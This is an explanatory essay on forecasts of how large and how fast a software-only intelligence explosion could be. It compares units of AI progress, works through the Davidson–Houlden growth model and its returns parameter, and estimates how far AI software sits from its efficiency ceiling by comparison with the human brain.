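# Forecasts of the size and duration of a software intelligence explosion

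## What is being forecast, and in what units?

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI algorithms and data, the better systems do more of that research, and progress accelerates without any more computer chips. AI companies already use AI to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. Forecasters ask how far the improvement would run before it slowed, and how many months or years it would take, if AI could do the whole job of an AI researcher. Some expect less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and others expect many factors of ten. Much of this gap is a disagreement about facts, but some of it comes from the units, because two forecasters can both predict ten years of progress in one year and mean gains that differ by a factor of 100,000.

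The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument included no rate or end point, and recent forecasters have tried to estimate both.

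### The loop, on a fixed stock of chips

AI improves either because developers use more computing power ("compute") or because they use it better. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define "software" as everything other than the hardware. This includes a model's architecture, the algorithm that trains it and the data it learns from. It also includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular use), scaffolding (code around a model that lets it use tools or work with other models) and inference methods (ways of getting more out of a model while it is answering).

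Suppose AI can do software research unaided. A company runs many copies of its best system as researchers, and they find a training method that needs half the compute. The company can now train an equally capable system with less compute and run more copies, or train a more capable system with the same compute. Either way, it gains research labour without new staff or chips, and it uses that labour to find the next improvement. But researchers, whether human or AI, find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

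Forecasters hold the stock of chips fixed, though nobody expects companies to stop buying them once an intelligence explosion begins. Sceptics of an explosion have usually pointed to hardware, which takes factories and time to expand, and a fixed stock isolates what software could do alone. Software also has the shortest delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning takes much less. Getting new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of the chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. If software can sustain an explosion by itself, most of it could be over before the chip industry responded. Any chips that arrived in the meantime would add to the progress, so forecasts that assume fixed chips are conservative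 in that one respect. Fixed chips also mean a fixed supply of compute for experiments, and much of the later disagreement is about how much that matters.

The forecasts also need a starting point, which is the full automation of AI research, when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. This definition is too loose for a calculation, because it covers both replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI, which would barely change the amount of research labour, and replacing each with a million much better ones, which would increase it enormously. In its simulation, Forethought therefore assumes that ASARA can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 artificial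 ones of the same average ability, each doing a month's thinking in a day.

The figure of 900 is a compromise. With a lower threshold, say ten times the labour, the forecast period would begin while progress was still fairly slow and much of it still came from growing compute, which the simulation leaves out. A threshold of 100,000 times would exclude a good part of the explosion. Some forecasters start near that higher threshold. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers where a leading laboratory has a few hundred, which is more than 100,000 times the labour. His forecast for the first year differs from Forethought's partly because the two have different starting points.

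### Size, duration and peak pace

Most forecasters measure progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A year later, it has chips for 3.2 times as many operations, and its software needs 3.2 times fewer operations for the same result. Its effective compute has grown about tenfold (3.2 × 3.2), so the new training run is equivalent to one with about 10²⁷ operations on the old software. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, and a factor of a thousand is three. Chips and software each contributed half an order of magnitude. If the company had kept the same chips, it would have gained only the half from software.

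The size of a software intelligence explosion is the number of orders of magnitude by which software efficiency improves before the feedback loop runs down. It cannot exceed the distance to the ceiling, which is the greatest efficiency that AI software can reach on given hardware. Forethought calls this ceiling the effective limit. Duration is the time the gain takes. Peak pace is the fastest rate along the way. It matters a great deal to anyone trying to react in time, and it can differ a lot between explosions of equal size and duration. For example, software might gain three orders of magnitude in one year, when one a year has been normal. If the gain comes evenly, AI progresses at three times the normal pace throughout. If two of the three orders arrive in the first two months, the pace is twelve times normal in those months and barely above normal for the remaining ten.

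Forethought suggests a theoretical maximum pace about 100 times that of recent years, with effective compute doubling roughly every day instead of every three months. A thousandfold gain would then take ten days, compared with three years at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. This maximum rests on a guess that developers could deploy and test some fine-tuning and scaffolding improvements within a day. Davidson and his co-authors do not predict that progress will get this fast, since regulation could intervene or software could reach its ceiling first. A more distant ceiling would increase both the total gain and the peak pace, because progress would have longer to accelerate. Among the scenarios they find fairly plausible, one has a rapid explosion that slows after about three orders of magnitude of progress, and another has six or more orders of magnitude within months.

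### Converting between the units

Forethought states its main results in years of AI progress, meaning the progress that a typical recent year brought from compute and software together. It assumes that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year and that half of recent progress came from software. One year of AI progress therefore equals one order of magnitude of effective compute, or two years of software progress. Forethought's simulation gives a probability of about 60% to three years of AI progress occurring in one year on fixed chips, which would require six years of software progress at the recent rate.

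Aschenbrenner's unit is smaller than Forethought's, though it sounds almost the same. In Situational Awareness, he forecasts that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He counts only algorithmic progress, at half an order of magnitude a year. His decade is five orders of magnitude or somewhat more, while ten years of AI progress in Forethought's sense would be ten orders of magnitude.

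| Progress within one year, on fixed chips | Gain in effective compute | Years of software progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year of AI progress | 10-fold | 2 |
| 3 years of AI progress | 1,000-fold | 6 |
| A decade of algorithmic progress (Situational Awareness) | 100,000-fold | 10 |
| 10 years of AI progress | 10-billion-fold | 20 |

The figures in the last column are uncertain because nobody knows the recent pace of software progress well. Forethought cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to between a quarter and nearly three quarters of an order of magnitude a year, so a thousandfold gain could equal anywhere from four to twelve years of progress at the past pace. The Epoch figure also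 omits gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which is one reason Eth and Davidson settle on a shorter doubling time of about six months.

In Forethought's simulation, "software doubles" means that software has improved enough to help research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. More efficient training also produces more capable models, and a more capable model helps research more than a second copy of the old one. Forethought therefore assumes that software in this sense has doubled every three months, while training efficiency has doubled every six. So one doubling of software in the simulation is only half a doubling of training efficiency.

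Other forecasters count the months between capability milestones instead of measuring effective compute, for example from an AI that codes better than any human to one that far outclasses the best human AI researchers. Months are easier to picture and, in principle, to check. But converting them into a measure of size requires estimating how far apart the milestones are, which takes a good deal of guesswork. To compare its results with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, Forethought had to place that scenario's superintelligent AI researcher on its own scale, using a series of estimates that could each be off by a lot. The scenario defines this system as exceeding the best human by twice the margin by which the best human at an AI company exceeds the median one. Forethought took the median researcher to be about the thousandth best in the world, which makes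 the margin a thousandfold improvement in rank, and twice the margin a millionfold one. It multiplied this by another hundred for the step from ASARA up to the best human. Then it borrowed a guess that the resulting 100-million-fold improvement in rank takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or six years of AI progress.

### What counts as an explosion

There is no generally agreed threshold for a software intelligence explosion. The most common test is whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation. That depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, more time if r is below 1, and the same time if r is exactly 1, which means steady exponential growth. Forethought uses the test in this form, so any acceleration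 counts. Its paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also requires progress to be rapid, but doesn't put a number on "rapid".

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives roughly even odds that a "software-only singularity", his term for a software intelligence explosion, is feasible. He defines this as one that yields more than 500 times the effective compute that the existing trend would give. A factor of 500 is 2.7 orders of magnitude. Greenblatt equates it with about five years of algorithmic progress, which is a little under three years of AI progress in Forethought's unit. Because the factor is measured relative to the trend, the total gain would have to exceed 5,000-fold if the explosion took a year in which effective compute would have grown tenfold anyway.

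Software progress can pass either test while failing the other. If r is 1.1 and the ceiling is only one order of magnitude away, progress would accelerate for a while and then stop at a tenfold gain, which passes the acceleration test but falls far short of Greenblatt's. If r is instead slightly below 1, but full automation immediately makes software progress ten times faster (the size of this jump is the initial speed-up), progress would slow from the first day. If it still averaged eight times the old pace over the first year, software would gain four orders of magnitude in that year and pass Greenblatt's test. A probability of "an intelligence explosion" therefore means little until the forecaster names the test. The word "fizzle", for a loop that gives a brief or small acceleration and then slows, is equally ambiguous. Some Epoch AI researchers expect the loop to fade within one order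 of magnitude, which would be a fizzle by Greenblatt's standard even if r began above 1.

### Forecasts before there was data

Earlier writers mostly forecast duration and did not specify size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds". He included seconds because a processor performs billions of steps per second, while a human neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover from firing. He expected the AI to make large gains without waiting for new chip factories, but he allowed it to rent or steal more hardware, so his scenario does not assume a fixed amount of hardware. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, was also unsure how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, and thought days or weeks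 plausible.

An example from Yudkowsky shows why such a range is hard to narrow by argument alone. In the first nuclear reactor, at Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same growth per generation but no delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy, but the same arithmetic applies to AI, because you can't work out how fast a self-reinforcing process grows without knowing how long each cycle takes. For present-day AI, the main delay is the roughly three months of training. That is a strong reason to doubt an explosion lasting seconds or days, at least at the start, although better software could also shorten the training.

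Yudkowsky proposed that people on every side of the debate write down explicit functions relating research effort to results, check them against history, and calculate their forecasts from them. He did not claim to know the correct function.

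## How does a model of the loop produce a size and a duration?

Economists already had a function of the kind Yudkowsky asked for. Over the 20th century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a law that can explain this, in which each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Several recent models of a software intelligence explosion, including Forethought's simulation, apply Jones's law to AI. Davidson and Houlden (2025), who built the simulation, use the law in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* to calculate how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before. Adding up the doublings gives a size and a duration.

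### The growth law

Call the level of software S, research labour L, and the compute available for experiments C. Labour and compute combine into research input, R, which drives software progress:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

pace of software progress = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

The constant a only sets the speed at the start. How the speed changes afterwards depends on the three exponents.

The labour share, α, is the part of software progress that comes from researchers' thinking rather than from compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0.5. At that value, if a company doubled its research staff and kept the same compute, its research input would rise by 41%.

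The crowding parameter, λ, accounts for the effort wasted when many people work on a problem at once, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps can't start until others finish. The simulation uses λ = 0.6, so doubling the research input raises the pace by 52% instead of 100%. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for this value of λ. The product of α and λ is the parallel-labour exponent, p, which is 0.3 at these values. Doubling the research staff overnight would therefore speed up software progress by only 23%.

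The last exponent, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed research effort would improve software by the same percentage every month. At β = 0.25, which Davidson and Houlden's median estimates imply, that percentage falls by 16% each time software doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

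So far, the law could describe human research in any field. To model the feedback loop, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI does all the research and make L proportional to S. With C fixed, the percentage growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα − β). At the median values, each doubling of software doubles the labour, which raises the growth rate by 23%, but also leaves harder problems, which lower it by 16%. Together, these effects make software grow about 3.5% faster after each doubling.

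Making labour proportional to software treats a more intelligent AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies, which is a big simplification. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) says that a model in which AI only becomes cheaper to run describes a "labour explosion". He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives more reason to doubt an explosion. It models efficiency and capability separately and derives a condition for each. The efficiency condition has the same form as Davidson and Houlden's, but an explosion requires both, so a high return on efficiency can't make up for too low a return on capability. A model with a single r has no separate capability condition, so it can't show an explosion failing for that reason.

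### The doubling-time rule

If software grows 3.5% faster after each doubling, each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the last. For any values of the exponents, the next doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long. Davidson and Houlden rewrite this in terms of p and the returns to software research, r, which equals λα/β:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

They prefer r to β because r is easier to estimate from history. Suppose that software and research labour both grow at steady rates while compute stays fixed. Software's growth rate can stay steady only if the extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so α × λ × (growth rate of labour) = β × (growth rate of software). Rearranging this gives r as the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. Researchers can estimate both rates without knowing any of the three exponents. In practice,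 compute has not stayed fixed, so the evidence for r needs correcting for that.

Whether doublings get shorter or longer depends only on r, but p determines how quickly their length changes. A low p therefore makes an explosion more gradual and a fizzle last longer. An earlier calculation by Forethought left out crowding and the limited share of labour, which amounts to setting p at 1. It started from a doubling time of one month, and with r at 0.7 the next doublings took 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, each 35% longer than the last. With p at 0.3, each would take only 9% longer. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last when p is 1, and 87% as long when p is 0.3.

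The rule also depends on how labour and compute combine. Davidson and Houlden multiply them, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. If the elasticity is below 1, compute caps the pace of progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that progress then explodes only if software improvements get easier to find as software advances, and in that case a fixed staff of humans could also set off an explosion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves compute out of the law, which makes r equal to λ/β. With Davidson and Houlden's λ and β, r would rise from 1.2 to 2.4. The paper acknowledges that experiments probably matter too, and treats an explosion as plausible but unproven.

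### What happens if r never changes

At Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up, a factor of eight, the first doubling after full automation takes 0.375 months instead of three, or about 11 days. With p at 0.3 and r constant, the rule gives these times:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 30 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | 2.3 months | 3.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.3 months |
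| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 3.2 months | 5.5 months | 7.1 months | 11 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 3.8 months | 7.5 months | 11.3 months | never |
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 7.6 months | 38 months | 159 months | never |

The value of r makes little difference to the first ten doublings, which improve software a thousandfold as the simulation measures it. They take less than eight months even if progress slows from the first day. The value of r matters much more over thirty doublings, which take seven months at r = 1.2 and thirteen years at r = 0.6.

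When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. At r = 2.4, each doubling takes 0.886 times as long as the last, so the total time is 0.375 + 0.332 + 0.294 + … = 0.375/(1 − 0.886), or about 3.3 months. At r = 1.2, the factor is 0.966 and the total is about 11 months. In both cases, software in the model becomes infinitely good at the end of that time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

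A toy example from Forethought has the same property and is easier to check by hand. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so two AIs can then run on the same hardware. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers, which the two AIs finish in a month and a half. The doublings last 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2, 3, 4.5 months and so on, and progress keeps slowing.

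A model with constant r gives the time a given gain would take, but it can't forecast a size because software in the model grows without limit. If r is above 1, software becomes infinite on a particular date. If r is 1 or below, software still passes every level eventually, even in the fizzle at r = 0.6.

### How seriously to take the singularity

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that some effect missing from the equations must take over before then. With r at 2.4, doubling times become strangely short before the singularity at month 3.3. After 20 doublings the next one takes a day, and after 40 it takes about two hours.

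Ord also shows that the singularity depends heavily on the choice of equation. In Jones's law, the pace of progress is proportional to some power of the technology level. Any power above 1 makes growth faster than exponential and leads to a singularity. (Ord calls this power r, but it is a different quantity from Forethought's r. An r of 1.2 in the simulation corresponds to a power of 1.05.) Other equations produce a singularity if the time taken by each small gain, added up all the way to infinity, has a finite total. Ord's main example of growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity is a pace proportional to A × log(A), where A is the level of technology. The growth rate is then proportional to the number of doublings so far, so successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum has no limit.

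An economist might object that this is unlikely because it falls in a very narrow gap between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord answers that the gap looks narrow only to someone who has already assumed a power law and is wondering about its exponent. Forethought argues for the power law on the grounds that the easiest ideas come first and that each idea improves software by some percentage. It also points to other technologies, such as solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Forethought calls this evidence speculative or indirect, and says the form of the law is one of the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn the analysis.

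The choice between these two equations makes little difference, though, to a forecast of a large but finite gain. Under the power law with r = 1.2, the growth rate rises by 41% over ten doublings. Under Ord's logarithmic law, it rises by almost the same amount between the 24th doubling and the 34th. Starting from the 24th, with a first doubling of 11 days, the logarithmic law needs about 11.5 months for 60 more doublings and never reaches infinity. The power law needs 9.6 months for the same gain and reaches infinity six weeks later.

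Ord's argument about generation time is more damaging to the fastest forecasts. Generation time is the time from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it. If it can't fall below some minimum, there can be no singularity, however large each improvement is. Davidson and Houlden included retraining in one version of their model, where each time the pace of progress doubles, developers give up one doubling of software to halve the length of training runs. At r = 2.4, this delays the singularity only from 3.3 months to 3.8, because training times can still shrink towards zero. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time can't shrink any further. That would limit the pace of progress but leave open how far it could go.

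### Adding a ceiling

A forecast of size needs a limit on the level of software, and the growth law doesn't contain one. Researchers who take an explosion seriously agree that a limit exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that the software feedback loop has to plateau, though very far above today's level. But many analytic models leave the limit out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, defines an explosion by what happens as technology grows towards infinity. That definition makes it simple to test whether progress accelerates, but it can't be used to predict where the acceleration stops.

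Davidson and Houlden add the ceiling through r. At the ceiling no amount of research would improve software any further, so r must be zero there. They assume that it gets there in a straight line, falling by the same amount each time software doubles. If the ceiling is D doublings away and r starts at r₀, then after n doublings

r = r₀ × (1 − n/D)

When software is halfway to the ceiling, measured in doublings, r has fallen to half its starting value. Since p stays the same, β rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as r falls from 1.2 to 0.6. This rise in β means that each doubling of software makes further ideas harder to find by a larger factor than the one before.

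The simulation then repeatedly doubles software, adds the time taken to a running clock, calculates the next doubling time from the current r, and lowers r by one step. Its only inputs are the first doubling time, the starting r, the number of doublings to the ceiling, and p.

### Where the pace peaks

The pace peaks when r has fallen to 1. Putting r = 1 into the ceiling rule gives

n/D = 1 − 1/r₀

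An explosion that starts with r at 1.2 therefore peaks one sixth of the way to the ceiling, and one that starts at 2.4 peaks 58% of the way. Both p and the initial speed-up affect how fast progress is at the peak and how soon the peak comes, but not how far along the way to the ceiling it occurs. For instance, doubling the initial speed-up halves every duration and doubles the peak pace.

Suppose the ceiling is 60 doublings away, a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic. That is 30 doublings of training efficiency, or about nine orders of magnitude. With p at 0.3 and a first doubling of 0.375 months, Davidson and Houlden's rule gives:

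| Starting r | Pace peaks after | Time to the peak | Peak pace, compared with the start | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 35 doublings | 3.6 months | 16 times | 57 |
| 1.2 | 10 doublings | 3.3 months | 1.2 times | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0 (slows from the start) | none | 1 | 11 |

The middle row passes the acceleration test, but progress at its fastest is only about a fifth faster than on the first day. Nearly all its speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, whereas at a starting r of 2.4 most of it comes from the loop itself. The middle row still produces 30 doublings in a year, when four a year had been normal, and most of them happen after the peak, while progress is slowing.

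The explosion also covers less than the full distance to the ceiling, because the last stretch, in which r approaches zero, takes too long for anyone to count it as part of an explosion. If r starts at 1.2, software covers half the distance in the first year. The next ten doublings take nearly two more years, and the ten after that take over 80. A forecaster therefore has to choose a cut-off, which Davidson and Houlden do by reporting how many years' worth of progress fit into one year, or into four months.

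### If returns decline in some other way

For convenience, the model assumes that r falls in a straight line. Davidson and Houlden write that this assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction", and they describe an alternative for each.

Returns might fall early, while software is still far below the ceiling, because many orders of magnitude of improvement might require huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run. In the model, this is hard to distinguish from a nearer ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 60 doublings away and r starts at 1.2, but r falls three times as steeply as it would under the rule, so that it would reach zero after 20 doublings. The pace then peaks after about three doublings, and software doubles 17 times in the first year instead of 30. The other 40 doublings would be physically possible but wouldn't happen during the explosion.

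Returns might instead stay close to their starting value until software is within an order of magnitude of the ceiling, as in the familiar S-shaped curve. Ord gives the simplest equation for this curve, which multiplies exponential growth by one minus the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, this factor reduces the growth rate by only 10%, and at a thousandth, by 0.1%. Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025), uses a similar factor, which multiplies software growth by a number between 0 and 1 and falls to zero at the maximum level of software. This slows growth directly, whereas Davidson and Houlden lower r, which in turn slows growth. *GATE* also models a much wider loop, in which automation raises economic output and a planner reinvests part of it in chips and research, so its results are not forecasts of what software could do on a fixed stock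 of chips.

Adding Ord's brake to Davidson and Houlden's growth law, with r otherwise constant and the ceiling still 60 doublings away, changes the forecast greatly. The pace now peaks about four doublings short of the ceiling if r is 1.2, and about three short if r is 2.4. At r = 1.2, the peak pace is 6.5 times the starting pace instead of 1.2 times, and the first 50 doublings take about nine months instead of more than 80 years. At r = 2.4, the peak pace is nearly 900 times the starting pace, with software doubling every 20 minutes.

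The 20 minutes is not credible, because no developer could train or even test an improved system in that time. If returns hold up until close to the ceiling, the shortest possible generation time would stop the acceleration first. For example, if software could never double in less than a day, then at a constant r of 2.4 it would reach that limit after 20 doublings, three months in. It would then continue at one doubling a day and get close to the ceiling about six weeks later.

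## How far is AI software from its ceiling?

AI software must have a ceiling, since no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert, but nobody has a theory of where it is. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two steps. First they compare the computation needed to train an AI researcher with the computation a human brain performs in growing up and learning the same job. Then they guess how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a brain does. They conclude that when AI first automates all AI research, software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below its ceiling, a range that spans a factor of ten billion.

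### What a human education costs

Researchers count computation in FLOP (floating point operations), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind that AI chips perform. A brain doesn't literally do these, so the usual question is how many FLOP a computer would need each second to perform tasks as well as a brain does. Davidson and Houlden use 10¹⁵. They allow 30 years for learning, which is about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning costs

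10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Almost all the uncertainty is in the 10¹⁵ figure. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The method he relies on most adds up what the brain's parts do. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total is very roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith finds plausible. He gives less weight to estimates that scale up from an artificial system imitating one part of the brain, such as the retina. He also uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound, since physics requires a minimum energy for each bit a computer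 erases. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, has the same central estimate of 10¹⁵, but this isn't independent support because she draws on Carlsmith's report. She then assumes that a transformative AI (TAI) system would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its thinking, partly because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain.

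If we use Carlsmith's range instead of the single figure, a lifetime of learning takes between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. He warns that the experts he found may have leaned towards low numbers. He also points out that memory and connection speed, rather than FLOP, are often the bottleneck. A program that matched the brain's learning efficiency in FLOP might therefore still run poorly on today's chips.

### From the first automated researcher to the brain

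Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company uses 10²⁸ FLOP to train ASARA, the first AI that can replace all its human researchers. That is a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest developer could use by the end of the decade. Human learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so ASARA's training is 10,000 times less efficient.

This comparison is fair only if the two finished products are equally good. Davidson and Houlden assume that each FLOP does as much for AI research in ASARA as in an expert's brain, and they show that this fits their definition of full automation. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP that lasts about four months needs 10²¹ FLOP per second. If the company then runs the system on the same amount of compute, and a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it gets the equivalent of a million researchers. With 1,000 human employees, that is 1,000 for each, close to the 900 in the definition.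 Their argument therefore relies on the brain figure twice. If a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the same compute gives only ten extra researchers per employee, far short of the definition.

They widen the gap from 4 orders of magnitude to between 2 and 6, to allow for uncertainty about both the brain and the training run. But Carlsmith's range for the brain already gives 2 to 6 with the training run fixed at 10²⁸ FLOP, so any doubt about the training run should widen the range further. That doubt can be large. Cotra's median estimates for training a transformative system run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending mostly on how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. She calculated them for systems trained with 2020 methods, and better software has since reduced the compute that a given ability requires. A company that could afford only 10²⁸ FLOP would also have no ASARA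 until the compute required had fallen to that level.

The more compute a company needs to train ASARA, the further its software is from the ceiling, because software that needs an enormous training run to automate research is still poor and has a lot of room to improve. Software improvements made before ASARA use up part of that room, so estimates of the distance to the ceiling depend on the starting point. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 9 to 19 orders of magnitude above 2025 software, which includes about three that they expect before full automation.

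### Seven ways to beat the brain

The brain need not be the best possible learner. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a machine could do better, three concerning what the brain learns from and four concerning how it learns.

| Source of gain over human learning | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| More relevant data | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
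| Better data | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| The best of human variation | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| All seven | | 4–14 |

The estimated gain from relevance is a factor of 3. A machine-learning expert spends at most 8 hours a day on focused learning that helps with AI research, and probably much less, since some learning time goes to unrelated school subjects such as history and poetry. An AI could study relevant material 24 hours a day. Davidson and Houlden put the gain from data quality at a factor of at least 3 and plausibly 300. They argue that people learn much faster from material prepared by an outstanding teacher, and that AI could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of work beyond any human's ability.

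The brain has physical constraints because it is a living organ. Signals cross it slowly, so distant regions can't work closely together. Unlike the transformers behind today's language models, it can't reuse one set of connections in several places. And each synapse adjusts using only nearby information, whereas an AI training algorithm can adjust every connection based on the final error. But chips also have constraints, such as the time needed to fetch data from memory. Evolution could also develop the brain's hardware and learning method together, which AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips can't do.

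The argument from human variation is that some people learn much better than others with nearly the same brain, so combining the best genetic variants and pushing further in the same direction could add 100 IQ points or more. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that doubling the brain's computation is equivalent to adding 30 IQ points, so adding 100 points would be like having ten times the computation. The learning algorithm could improve because evolution searches blindly and gets stuck with bad designs. Giraffes, for example, have a nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it started. The human genome also limits the brain's algorithm to about 10⁹ bits, while AI could write a far longer one, or put knowledge in directly instead of learning it. Copies of an AI could share their internal states instead of coordinating through language as people do, which might make a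 large team more capable.

### The brain as an undertrained network

The largest item in the list is also the only one with a detailed calculation behind it. In 2022, DeepMind published a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger network and more data. It trained its language model Chinchilla by the resulting rule of about 20 pieces of data for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network). Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and count one piece of data per second, or 10⁹ in 30 years. Under the rule, a network that size would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data, which would take over 60 million years at one a second, so by this standard the brain is much too big for the experience it gets.

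The Chinchilla study also fitted a formula for a model's error, given its number of parameters N and pieces of data D:

error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

For the brain, the parameter term is 0.007 and the data term is 1.24. Nearly all the avoidable error comes from too little data, so removing most of the synapses would barely change the error. The network that reaches the same error with the least training compute has about 250 million parameters and learns from about 8 billion pieces of data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece of data, so this network needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. Davidson and Houlden first estimated from a graph that the reduction was more than five orders of magnitude. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu then wrote code to calculate it more precisely and found 4.5.

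That result depends heavily on what counts as a piece of data. Cotra notes, in a different context, that people read about four words a second and that fighter pilots can react within a tenth of a second. If the brain takes in ten pieces of data a second instead of one, the formula gives a saving almost two orders of magnitude smaller.

It's also doubtful whether the formula applies to brains at all. Applied literally, it implies that a network with a sixth of the parameters of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could match a human brain. By Besiroglu's figure, training would take 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the $10,000 chip Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020 could supply in under four days. Nobody thinks this is possible. DeepMind fitted the formula to language models' errors in predicting text, and the brain evidently learns far more from each piece of data than those models do.

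Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain might follow a completely different rule. They still expect a large gain because an animal can't spend thousands of years learning, so brains would have had to evolve to learn from too little data even if more would have been much better. This is a good argument that some gain exists, but it doesn't support any particular size, and the range is accordingly wide, from 10 to 100,000. The other six items add up to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude.

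### Adding up the gains

The lower ends of the seven ranges add up to about 4 orders of magnitude and the upper ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the 14 to 10 because it "seems extremely high" and because they may have counted some gains twice. Adding 2 to 6 for the gap between ASARA and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16. They treat all values from 6 to 16 as equally likely, with a midpoint of 11.

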